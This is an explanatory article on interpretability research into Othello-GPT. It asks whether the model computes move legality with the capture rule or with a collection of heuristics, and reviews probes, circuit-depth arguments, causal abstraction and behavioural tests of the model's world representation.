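# Does a model use Othello's capture rule or a collection of heuristics? How interpretability research tests the difference

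## Othello's capture rule and the model trained on its moves

Othello is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid and capture each other's discs by trapping them in straight lines. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from random games, without giving it the rules, a picture of the board or any indication that a board exists. After training, the move it rates most likely is almost always legal.

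Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, disagree about what produces that accuracy. The network might contain something that counts as the game's capture rule, or it might contain many local shortcuts that together give the right answer. Li and colleagues chose Othello to study this sort of question because a short program can compute the true board after any list of moves, yet there are far too many possible games for a network to memorise. They wanted a controlled case of the dispute over whether language models, which learn to predict the next word, pick up only the surface statistics of text or also some model of the process behind it.

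### The rules

Here letters name rows and numbers name columns, so A1 is the top left corner and A8 the top right. Play begins with four discs in the centre. In the setup used for Othello-GPT, Black has discs on D4 and E5, White has discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first.

A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps at least one opposing disc. Going out from the new disc along a row, column or diagonal, there must be one or more opposing discs without a gap, and then a disc of the player's own. Such a line is a capture ray. To write this as a formula, let $B(s)$ be the content of square $s$ from the point of view of the player about to move: mine, theirs or empty. Let $d$ be one of the eight directions and $n$ the number of trapped discs. Then

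$$\text{Ray}(s,d,n) = \Big[\bigwedge_{k=1}^{n} B(s+kd)=\text{theirs}\Big] \wedge \big[B(s+(n+1)d)=\text{mine}\big]$$

$$\text{Legal}(s) = \big[B(s)=\text{empty}\big] \wedge \bigvee_{d}\ \bigvee_{n=1}^{6} \text{Ray}(s,d,n)$$

A ray that would run off the board counts as false. The number $n$ is at most 6 because a line of eight squares must also hold the new disc and the disc at the far end. One capture ray is enough to make a square legal.

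When a player places a disc, that disc and every trapped disc on every capture ray from its square become the player's. All other discs keep their owner, no disc moves to another square, and the turn passes. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player cannot decline to flip a trapped disc, a ray cannot skip over one of the player's own discs, and a player with no capture available forfeits the turn.

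Suppose Black opens with C5. Directly below it is a White disc on D5, and below that a Black disc on E5, so C5-D5-E5 is a capture ray and D5 turns Black. White now has a single disc, on E4, and three legal replies, each capturing along a ray that ends at that disc. Say White plays C6. D5 is now Black and lies on the diagonal C6-D5-E4, so it turns White again.

| Moves so far | To move | Black discs | White discs | Legal moves |
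|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Black | D4, E5 | D5, E4 | C5, D6, E3, F4 |
| C5 | White | C5, D4, D5, E5 | E4 | C4, C6, E6 |
| C5, C6 | Black | C5, D4, E5 | C6, D5, E4 | C7, D6, E3, F4 |

D5 has changed owner twice in two moves. It stays White even though it now sits between Black discs on C5 and E5, because a disc flips only when it lies on a ray from the disc just placed. Earlier moves also affect which moves are legal next. Black may play D6, which would capture D5 along the line D6-D5-D4. Had White answered with E6 instead of C6, D5 would have stayed Black and D6 would be illegal.

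A move can also fail purely because of whose turn it is. After Black's C5, a disc on F4 would capture E4 for Black, but it captures nothing for White, who is to move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, give such moves a class of their own among rule violations. This is why the formula uses "mine" and "theirs" and not the two colours: with relative labels, one formula serves both players. (Some papers write "yours" or "opponent" for "theirs".)

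A disc's relative label switches between "mine" and "theirs" every turn unless the disc is captured. A captured disc stays "theirs" because it now belongs to the player who has just moved. In the opening above, D4 stays Black throughout, so its label goes from "mine" to "theirs" and back to "mine". D5 is captured twice, so it changes colour twice but is "theirs" before each of the three turns.

The coordinates in the original papers may differ from standard Othello notation, which uses letters for columns and numbers for rows. The handbook chapter *Rules and notation* credits the standard notation to the game's inventor, Goro Hasegawa. Swapping rows with columns leaves the starting position unchanged, so a legal list of moves stays legal under either reading, and only the board diagram flips across its diagonal.

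The World Othello Federation lists Black's opening moves as C4, D3, E6 and F5, so its starting position has the two colours swapped relative to the one used here. A sample move list in Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, begins with D3, which is illegal from the position used here. Replacing each column number $n$ with $9-n$ converts one setup into the other. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* sometimes numbers columns from zero, so C0 there is C1 here.

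### What the model receives and what it predicts

Li and colleagues numbered the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, leaving out the four in the centre. A4 is number 4 and H6 is number 58. The network receives the two-move game above as 21, 22. Each number only selects a vector of 512 adjustable values, which are random when training starts. The input contains no colours, flips or geometry, so the network has to learn from the games that C4 is related to B4. Nanda counts 61 symbols, including one for a pass.

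The training set holds 20 million games, with almost 3.8 million more held out for testing. Li and colleagues also trained a version on expert games (about 140,000, including some set aside for validation), but Othello-GPT here means the model trained on random play. They did not train it to win. At every position in a game, it receives the moves so far and must assign a probability to each possible next move.

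The ideal prediction depends on how the random games were generated, and descriptions of this differ slightly. Li and colleagues say they sampled uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, which are finished games. Taken literally, that would favour moves that leave more ways to continue. Nanda says the generator chose each move uniformly from the legal ones, and the model's outputs fit this account. In the games Nanda examined, the legal moves had nearly identical log probabilities of around −2 (roughly one in seven each), while illegal moves had log probabilities of around −11 (about one in 60,000).

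On that account the ideal output is easy to derive. Let $L$ be the set of legal moves after some list of moves, and $q(m)$ the probability that the model gives to move $m$. Training penalises the model by $-\log q(m)$ for whichever move came next, so the average penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{m\in L}\log q(m).$$

This is smallest when $q(m)=1/|L|$ for every legal move and zero for every other move. After C5, C6, the best possible output is therefore a probability of one quarter for each of C7, D6, E3 and F4. If a model reaches this optimum in every position, its output shows exactly which moves are legal, although each training example showed only one of them.

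### Inside the network

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. Cao and colleagues report that it takes at most 59 moves as input, one fewer than a full game of 60.

For each position in the move list the transformer keeps one running vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. It starts as the vector for the move at that position, together with information about where in the list the move stands. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write one layer as two additions:

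$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h=1}^{8}\text{Att}_h(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into one score per move, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is the sum of everything added to the stream, a researcher can calculate how much each component contributed to it.

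The terms $\text{Att}_h$ are attention heads, eight in each layer. They are the only components that carry information from one position in the list to another. A head assigns weights only to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of what it reads there, and adds the result to the current stream.

The MLP, or feed-forward part, has 2,048 neurons per layer and works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, produces a value near zero unless that sum is high enough, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that value. A single neuron could in principle respond when C5 is empty, D5 is theirs and E5 is mine, and raise the score for C5.

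Researchers train probes to find out what the stream contains. A linear probe for one square multiplies the stream by a 3×512 table of weights and converts the three results into probabilities for mine, theirs and empty. The network stays frozen, and an ordinary Othello program supplies the correct labels. A simple probe is better because, as Nanda points out, a sufficiently powerful one could read off the list of moves and work out the board by itself. Its success would then reveal little about the network.

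Even a simple probe shows only that the model contains the information. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) distinguishes this from the claim that the model's predictions depend on the information. Testing that claim requires an intervention, in which researchers change the internal value and see whether the predicted moves change to match.

In ablation, the bluntest intervention, the researcher sets a component's contribution to zero or to its average over many games and measures what gets worse. A large effect shows that the prediction depended on the component. A small effect is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network may compensate for the loss of a component that normally matters. This is a particular concern here because the network was trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step and so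 encourages backups. Nanda also saw signs that the last MLP layer adjusts its output when something earlier in the network changes.

### From moves to board, and from board to legal moves

The task is to turn the list of moves into a board state, and then to turn the board state into a set of legal moves. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) separates these two steps in its definition of an Othello-like game, which consists of a starting board, an update rule that computes a new board from the current board and a move, and a validation rule that determines the legal moves on a board. The two rules can vary independently. For example, one variant keeps Othello's legality test and changes only which discs flip.

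The first part is much harder than the second for a transformer. Finding the empty squares is simple, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its name has appeared in the list. To work out who owns the occupied squares, a programmer would use a loop that updates the board after each move. The loop is hard to avoid because each capture depends on earlier ones. For example, C6 captured D5 only because C5 had captured it first. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers and no loop. Nanda and colleagues note that running the updates one after another would take about 60 layers, one for each move in a game, and Othello-GPT has 8.

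Othello-GPT cannot track who owns each disc by applying the capture rule move by move through a whole game. It would have to compute the board after each move from the board after the previous one. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, even for earlier moves, so each update would take another layer, and the network would run out of layers before the end of the game. It could still use some other exact method, or a collection of heuristics that correct one another's errors.

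The second part, determining which moves are legal given the board, doesn't face this obstacle. Each ray is a condition on a small, fixed set of squares and can be checked independently of the others, so a few layers are enough to check them all and combine the results. The model could therefore implement the rule exactly within its layers.

So the question of rule or heuristic applies separately to how the network works out who owns each square and how it decides which moves are legal. A network could estimate ownership from rough cues and then apply an exact legality test to the estimate, or it could compute ownership exactly and judge legality from rough cues. The final output alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, because an error can come from a faulty test or from a sound test on a wrong board. For example, if the network wrongly represented D5 as Black after C5, C6, a perfect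 legality test would leave out the legal move D6.

The network need not divide the task this way. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies as showing that the model first updates its board and then uses it to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this order by comparing the earliest layer at which a probe reads the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the legal moves are correct. From around move 30, they found games in which the moves were correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that on a crowded board the network may have simpler ways to find a legal move, such as detecting that a square is empty and has certain neighbours. The network still uses its board in those late positions, because when they edited the board inside the network,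 the predicted moves mostly changed to match.

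## What each hypothesis claims and what it predicts

Even if the network has computed the board state correctly, it could find the legal moves in several ways, and "it uses the capture rule" describes more than one of them.

A shared routine would be a single mechanism that tests for a capture ray from any square in any direction. A programmer would write it as a loop that starts at the empty square, steps outward across one or more of the opponent's discs, and succeeds if it reaches one of the player's own.

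An exact list would have a separate check for every ray pattern, meaning a ray with a fixed empty square, direction and length. One check would cover C5-D5-E5 and another C5-D5-E5-F5, and the two would share no parts. Each check would always be right about its own ray, and together the checks would cover every ray on the board.

Fallible cues would be signals that are often right but sometimes wrong, so the network would have to add up many of them to get the correct answer. "An empty square next to an opponent's disc is legal" is one such cue. It covers every legal move on any board, but it also covers illegal ones. After the moves C5, C6, thirteen empty squares touch a White disc, and the cue is wrong about nine of them because only four are legal for Black. Another cue might lower the score of B7, because the diagonal of three White discs next to it (C6, D5, E4) ends in an empty square.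 With enough corrections like this, the total could be right on nearly every board, or even on all of them.

Since 2024, "bag of heuristics" has been the name for the claim that Othello-GPT combines many independent local rules, with no single short algorithm. The name doesn't distinguish between the last two possibilities, because an independent local rule can be exact or fallible.

The distinction between exact and fallible checks applies to the whole check, however many neurons compute it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small hand-built example. Part of the network uses two neurons, $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2-x_1)$, to test whether the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal. Both neurons are zero exactly when the inputs match, so together they are always right, although each alone misses half of the mismatches.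 In a network trained on the same sort of task, no group of neurons corresponded to the equality test, but the researchers found the test after rotating the space of activations. Conversely, a single neuron could carry the crude neighbour cue for one square.

### Counting the ray patterns

How long would an exact list have to be? A ray with $n$ trapped discs occupies $n+2$ squares in a line. A line of $L$ squares has $L-n-1$ places to put it, and it can point either way, so the line holds

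$$2\sum_{n=1}^{L-2}(L-n-1) = (L-1)(L-2)$$

ray patterns. For a full line of eight squares that is 42. The eight rows give 336 and the eight columns another 336. Each of the two diagonal directions has one line of eight squares and two each of seven, six, five, four and three, which makes $42+2(30+20+12+6+2)=182$, or 364 for both. The total is 1,036.

Nineteen of these patterns start from each of the four centre squares, and between 15 and 18 start from each of the other squares. The centre squares are never empty, so only the 960 patterns that start elsewhere can matter in play.

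| Trapped discs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray patterns, out of 1,036 | 336 | 260 | 192 | 132 | 80 | 36 |

The list is the legality rule itself, written out. In the formula for a legal move, the condition that the square is empty stands outside the "or" over directions and lengths. Moving it inside changes nothing:

$$\text{Legal}(s)=\bigvee_{d}\bigvee_{n=1}^{6}\Big(\big[B(s)=\text{empty}\big]\wedge \text{Ray}(s,d,n)\Big)$$

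Each large bracket is now one ray pattern. A network that checks all the patterns and outputs whether any of them holds will agree with the programmer's loop on every possible board, so no test based only on moves could tell the two apart.

The list is also affordable. Othello-GPT has 16,384 MLP neurons, so one neuron per usable pattern would take up about 6% of them.

The case for an exact list of checks is much weaker for disc ownership than for move legality. Legality checks need only cover short lines of squares, but each flip depends on earlier flips, so a list that determined ownership directly from the moves would have to cover the histories that lead to each outcome.

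### Does a rule look like heuristics when it runs in parallel?

One objection to the "bag of heuristics" description is that any rule would look that way inside a parallel machine. When an ordinary program uses nested loops to check for legal moves, the processor runs a long series of small local tests, and the algorithm is visible only in their order. If the tests all run at once, that order disappears and they look like unrelated checks.

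Binary addition shows the same thing. People learn it as a sequential procedure, carrying from right to left. A fast circuit works out all the carries at once. With $a_j$ and $b_j$ as the digits in place $j$, the carry into place $i$ is

$$c_i=\bigvee_{j<i}\Big(a_j\wedge b_j\wedge\bigwedge_{k=j+1}^{i-1}(a_k\vee b_k)\Big).$$

In an adder circuit, a place receives a carry if some lower place produces one and every place in between passes it on. This has the same structure as the Othello rule, in which an unbroken run of opposing discs leads to one of the player's own. The circuit adds, even though each of its parts is a small local test.

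The objection shows only that a network with many local checks could still be using the capture rule. But fallible heuristics running in parallel would also look like many local checks. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to measure whether each check is always right and whether the checks together cover every case.

A related proposal is that a set of checks counts as an algorithm if a short description generates it. The idea comes from circuit complexity, the study of how large and deep a circuit must be to solve a problem. Each circuit takes inputs of one fixed size, so a general task needs a family of circuits, one for each size. Without further conditions, these circuits could have nothing in common. A family could even "solve" the halting problem, which no program can solve, by having the right answer built in at each size. Theorists rule this out by requiring the family to be uniform,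 meaning that a single program can write out all the circuits.

This needs some adjustment for Othello, because the network deals with only one board size, and any single circuit is trivially uniform, since a program can contain a copy of it. The length of the shortest program can still be compared with the length of the list it generates. For the 1,036 exact checks, the program is shorter than the list, because two loops, one over directions and one over lengths, generate the checks for any square. A list with 36 arbitrary gaps needs a longer program, because the program has to specify the gaps.

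A short description distinguishes an orderly set of checks from an arbitrary one, but the checks can still be wrong. "Empty and next to an opponent's disc", applied to all 60 playable squares, is even shorter than the real rule, and it is wrong most of the time in the example above. A researcher may also be able to generate the network's checks with two loops even if the network contains nothing corresponding to those loops. Training may have built each check separately and arrived at an orderly set because the game is orderly. Such a network would have no single place where a change would alter all the checks.

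### What the architecture rules out

Two features of transformers make a shared routine harder to build than it sounds.

The same weights process every position in the list of moves. As Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, layers do not share weights with one another. Nor do the squares of the board. The whole board sits inside one vector at each position in the list, and the weights that test C5-D5-E5 are different numbers from those that test F2-F3-F4. A check learned at move 10 is automatically available at move 40, but a check learned in one corner is not automatically available in another. (A convolutional network, which slides one small filter across an image of the board, would have the second kind of sharing.)

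This makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that the network computes legality with a literal shared routine. It could in principle convert different rays to a common format and process them with the same neurons, but it would have to do this for dozens of squares in one pass. With thousands of neurons available, there is also little pressure to use fewer. Even a perfect solution to the task might therefore be a list.

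The other limit stops the network from updating the board move by move. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains this limit in terms of depth. Within one pass, information can travel at most as many steps as there are layers. If the network finishes its board in layer 6, the finished board from move 20 becomes readable only in layer 7, too late to help compute the board after move 21. The network therefore cannot contain a "flip calculator" that takes the previous board and a move and returns the next board, because such a component would need its own earlier output as input. Any information the network uses about earlier boards must be only partly worked out.

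Some who make this argument add that, for Othello-GPT, "partly worked out" means "probably true". That may be right for this network, but it does not follow from the architecture, because partial information can be exact. For example, a disc flips only when the new disc lies on a line with it. So if no move since move 12 has landed on the row, column or diagonals through D5, the owner of D5 has not changed since then. A network can determine this from the list of moves without computing who owns any disc.

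### Exact shortcuts

Liu and colleagues studied how much a shallow transformer can do with exact partial information. They considered any process in which a state changes step by step according to a fixed rule,

$$q_t=\delta(q_{t-1},\sigma_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the state after $t$ steps and $\sigma_t$ is the input at step $t$. They call this a semiautomaton. Othello fits the definition, with the board and the player to move as the state and the move as the input. A solution that needs far fewer layers than steps is, in their terms, a shortcut. The word often suggests something sloppy, but their theoretical shortcuts give the right answer on every input.

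The basic method is to combine changes instead of states. For example, seven presses of a light switch reverse the light, so a network can summarise them as "reverse" without knowing whether the light was on. It can work out the effect of each pair of inputs, then of each group of four, then eight. The required depth grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Sixty moves take six rounds of combining, since $2^6=64$, which is roughly comparable to Othello-GPT's 8 layers.

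In the general construction, the width of the vector grows in proportion to the number of possible states, and the width of the MLP grows with the square of that number. There are about $7\times10^{29}$ ways to arrange discs on an Othello board with the centre squares occupied. Even if only one in a billion could arise in play, that would leave more than $10^{20}$ states, and Othello-GPT's vector has 512 numbers. An exact method for Othello-GPT would have to make much more use of the game's structure. Liu and colleagues show that this can be done for a walker on a line of $n$ squares with a wall at each end, where two layers are enough however long the line is. Nobody has published such a solution for Othello, or shown that none would fit in Othello-GPT.

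For some processes, theory suggests that no transformer of fixed depth can keep track of the state as the input grows. Liu and colleagues prove this for processes whose steps can shuffle states in sufficiently complicated ways, such as all the rearrangements of five objects. The proof assumes that TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth with counting gates can solve, differs from NC¹, which allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. That assumption remains an open conjecture in late 2026, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), from November, still relies on it. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports, but Liu and colleagues' proof does not use that hypothesis.

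Othello on a fixed board is not one of the hard processes. Discs can flip back and forth, but every move adds a disc, so no position can occur twice in a game. If an illegal move counts as leaving everything unchanged, the game belongs to the lowest class in the November paper's hierarchy, called r-trivial, whose simplest members are variables that a program sets once and never changes. Transformers with fixed numerical precision can solve every problem in this class exactly. Some transformer can therefore track Othello boards without error, but the theorem does not show that 8 layers and 25 million parameters are enough.

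Trained networks find shortcuts that appear exact for small processes. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using sequences of 100 steps. For each semiautomaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Training was unstable, and the more complex processes needed deeper networks. When He and colleagues gave small transformers longer inputs, the models kept track of a sequence up to some length and then failed. That length increased with the number of layers.

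The shortcuts also became less accurate on the light-switch task when presses were much more or less common than in training. Liu and colleagues think the network counts the presses and then looks up whether the count is odd, but never learned the answers for counts it had rarely seen. An Othello model's mechanism could likewise be exact on all its training data and fail elsewhere, so errors on unusual boards do not by themselves show that the model relies on fallible cues.

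### What it takes to implement a rule

Even if researchers knew everything about the network and found that it contained a complete, exact list of heuristics, whether it was using the capture rule would depend on which standard from philosophy or cognitive science they applied.

Geiger and colleagues require the causal structure of the network to match that of the algorithm. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, $\tau$ a translation from the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ the matching translation for interventions. Then for every intervention $i$ that has a translation,

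$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))=\text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

For a network to implement an algorithm, changing a value inside the network must give the same result, once translated into the algorithm's terms, as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Researchers can test this with interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from the network's processing of one game into its processing of another. By this standard, a complete and exact list of ray patterns implements an algorithm with one yes-or-no variable for each pattern. It also implements the coarser algorithm "work out which squares satisfy the rule", which leaves out the intermediate steps. This doesn't mean it implements the programmer's loop, which has different intermediate variables.

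Whether Othello-GPT implements the capture rule or a list of heuristics depends on which translations between the network and an algorithm are allowed. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others, which shows that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Othello-GPT would then implement both the capture-rule loop and the list of heuristics, so asking which one it implements would not separate the two hypotheses. Many researchers avoid this problem by allowing only simple translations, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept the permissive definition, but they add that an implementation explains little unless it helps predict what the system will do in new cases.

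They also consider a network that matches an algorithm on every input except one. Strictly speaking, the network implements a different algorithm that includes the mistake. The simpler algorithm, without the mistake, may still be the better explanation, because it lets an observer call the mismatched output an error. The same would apply to an Othello network that lacks a few ray patterns.

A stricter tradition goes back to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that thought is systematic: anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reviews this tradition. A shared routine is systematic by design, since whatever can recognise a capture along row B can recognise one along row F, whereas an exact list is systematic only because training happened to supply both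 checks. Beckmann and Queloz apply a similar standard in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They reserve "principled understanding" for a compact circuit that replaces a collection of memorised facts, which excludes 960 separate checks. They also stress that a compact circuit can coexist with cruder heuristics in the same network, so the three hypotheses about Othello-GPT need not exclude one another.

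Griffiths and colleagues use David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. They argue that symbolic rules can be the correct description of the problem while the procedure in a network, or a brain, only approximates them. On this view, the capture rule explains Othello-GPT's predictions even if the mechanism consists entirely of fallible cues. This is reasonable, but it applies to any network that plays legally, so it cannot help to choose between the three claims, which are about the procedure.

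### Predictions

The useful part of the philosophical dispute is Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on new cases, because the hypotheses make different predictions there even when they agree on ordinary games. The table at the end of this section covers the legality half of the task. It assumes that the network represents the board correctly, since damage to that representation would cause errors on many moves at once under all three hypotheses.

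Tests on rare rays may not decisively separate the two hypotheses, because even a rare ray can appear many times in training. Twenty million games of about 60 moves contain some 1.2 billion positions, so a ray pattern that makes a move legal in only one position per million would still do so about 1,200 times. That is perhaps often enough for the model to learn a check for that pattern. To detect a missing check, researchers need boards where an uncommon ray is the only one that makes a square legal, because otherwise the model could identify the move as legal from another ray.

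A "shifted position" is the same arrangement of discs moved to another part of the board. If training included captures in both places, an exact list and a shared routine will both pass this test. To tell them apart, researchers would have to keep certain ray patterns out of the training games and then test whether the network still recognises them.

| Test | Shared routine | Exact list | Fallible cues |
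|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on a correctly represented board | None, or the same fault on every square and in every direction | Only where a particular check is missing, and then every time that ray alone makes the move legal | On boards with misleading combinations of cues; discs that are irrelevant under the rule affect the result |
| Rare and long rays | As accurate as for common ones, unless the routine has a maximum length, which would then apply everywhere | Perfect for patterns the network learned, with sharp gaps elsewhere | Accuracy declines gradually as rays get rarer or longer |
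| Ablations | Removing one part harms many squares and directions together | Removing one check harms one ray pattern, visibly only when no other ray makes the move legal | Removing one cue shifts many scores slightly, for legal and illegal moves alike |
| Shifted positions | Works in the new place, even if training never included that ray there | Works only if training built a check for that place | Varies with the place, because cues reflect what is common there |
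| New tasks | Retraining on a changed capture rule in one region carries over to the rest of the board | Each check needs its own retraining; tasks that use the same rays can reuse the checks | Carries over where the old cues remain reliable and fails where the new task needs distinctions they blur |

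## Evidence from the moves the model makes

The first evidence about how Othello-GPT works was how rarely it predicts an illegal move. Li and colleagues checked whether the model's top-rated next move was legal at every position in the held-out games. They also trained a model on 20 million random games from which they had removed every game that opens with C5.

| Training | Top-rated move illegal |
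|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 93.29% |
| Championship games | 5.17% |
| Random games | 0.01% |
| Random games without the C5 opening | 0.02% |

### Memorised games

Li and colleagues tested whether the model had memorised its training data by removing the games that opened with C5. Black has only four opening moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate barely rose. If the test games had the usual mix of openings, about a quarter of them began with C5. Even if all the extra errors occurred in those games, the error rate there would be only about 0.05%.

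Memorisation was already unlikely. There are about 1.9 billion ways to play the first twelve moves, so a new random game almost always differs from all 20 million training games by the twelfth move.

But the training data without C5 openings may still have included many of the boards those openings lead to, because, as Li and colleagues note, different move orders can reach the same board. For example, D6, C6, C5, which was still in the training data, leads to the same board as C5, C6, D6: Black on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5, and White on C6 and E4.

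The remaining games should also contain captures of every kind, because players still place discs on C5 later in games with other openings. A network with a separate check for each ray pattern could therefore have learned all of its checks from those games, and it would then do as well on this test as a network with a shared routine.

### Why near-perfect accuracy is weak evidence

The error rate measures only whether the model's top-rated move is legal. Black has four legal moves after C5, C6, and a model that rates D6 highest makes no error there, even if it treats the other three as illegal. A model can learn to find one legal move before it learns to identify them all, as the chess model in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) did. That model ended up almost perfect at both, even on unusual boards.

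*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme example. In a game called cumulative Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns, and the game ends only when every column is full. A move is legal if its column still has room. A "model" that gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened so far, contains no information about the board. Yet with columns that hold 1,000 discs, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

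A guess is much less likely to be legal in Othello, as the untrained model's 93% error rate shows. A milder version of the problem remains, because two different boards can share most of their legal moves, and a model that confused them would usually still name a legal one.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model has fully recovered a game's rules if it identifies exactly the legal moves in every position. A model that is only nearly perfect may not have recovered them, because a small average error can hide a complete failure on a rare type of position. Chawla and colleagues produced such a failure deliberately. They trained one model on both Othello and a variant with a different flipping rule, then disabled the components that select which game's rules apply. The total probability on legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability on moves legal only in the other game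 rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

### Comparing histories that reach the same board

Vafa and colleagues designed two tests that look further ahead than the next move. Let $q$ be a state of the game (the board and the player to move) and $s$ a list of moves that leads to it. Write $L^W(q)$ for all the sequences of further moves that the rules allow from $q$. The model's version, $L^m(s)$, contains every continuation in which the model gives each move a probability above a threshold $\epsilon$:

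$$L^m(s)=\{a_1\dots a_k : m(a_i\mid s\,a_1\dots a_{i-1})>\epsilon \text{ for all } i\}.$$

The model has recovered the game if $L^m(s)=L^W(q)$ for every state $q$ and every history $s$ that leads to it. Nobody can check all those sequences, so the tests compare two histories at a time. Let $\Delta^m$ be the set of continuations that the model accepts after history $s_1$ but not after history $s_2$. The *boundary* between the histories keeps only the continuations in $\Delta^m$ that do not merely extend a shorter one:

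$$\partial^m=\{x\in\Delta^m : \text{no shorter beginning of } x \text{ is in } \Delta^m\}.$$

The true boundary $\partial^W$ and the set $\Delta^W$ have the same definitions with the real rules in place of the model. (The idea comes from a theorem of Myhill and Nerode, which says that some continuation separates any two distinct states.)

The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5. White's legal moves after either one are C4 and E6, and no continuation is legal after one but not the other. The true boundary is therefore empty, and the model scores 1 if its own boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

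The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states. After C5, C6 Black may play D6, but after C5, E6 that move is illegal, so D6 belongs to the true boundary. The model gets two scores:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|\partial^W\cap\Delta^m|}{|\partial^W|}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|\partial^m\cap\Delta^W|}{|\partial^m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model also makes, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. Vafa and colleagues estimated both scores for the models that Li and colleagues had trained, sampling 30 continuations at a time with $\epsilon=0.01$.

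| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression score of 0.98 is impressive because a pair of histories fails if there is a single disagreement anywhere in 30 sampled continuations. Each continuation can run to the end of the game, so a pair can involve up to about 1,500 moves. A model can also train on random data and predict well, yet still score poorly on compression. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on random walks through Manhattan's streets. Nearly all its predicted turns were valid, and it scored 0.99 and 1.00 on distinction but only 0.50 on compression.

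Sampling can miss disagreements, so 0.98 is an upper bound. The choice of boards also makes both Othello tests easier than they sound. For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two of the games had reached. There are 390,216 ways to play the first eight moves, so two games out of a thousand seldom share a board much later than that. The paired histories therefore differ mostly in their first few moves, although the continuations are much longer. For the distinction test, they paired different boards from games of the same length. Two such boards usually differ in many squares, so boards that differ in a single disc would be a harder test.

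The championship model's compression score of 0.00 may partly reflect the test's 1% threshold. The model was trained to predict expert moves, so it may give a legal but bad move a probability below 1%. If that probability is 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another, the model fails the test without having misjudged the rules. The threshold matters little for the model trained on random games, which typically gives a legal move a probability of about one in seven and an illegal move about one in 60,000.

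### Forced detours

The detour test does not use the threshold. Vafa and colleagues had a model play out a game with its top-rated moves, but at each turn, with some probability, they replaced its move with either a random legal move or the legal move that the model rated lowest. The table gives the percentage of games that remained legal throughout.

| Model and type of replacement | 0% replaced | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
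|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, random | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Championship, lowest-rated | 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random games, random | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Random games, lowest-rated | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 97 |

A single detour often makes the championship model fail. At a replacement rate of 1%, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one detour, and 30% to 34% of games failed. That means roughly two thirds to three quarters of the games with a detour failed. The 100% result without detours is weak evidence, because a model that always plays its top choice from the starting position plays the same game every time. The model trained on random games did not have this problem, even when replacements made up half the moves. The small variations in its results are within the sampling error.

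The comparison does not show why the championship model fails, because its training games were both far fewer (about 112,000 versus 20 million) and of a different kind.

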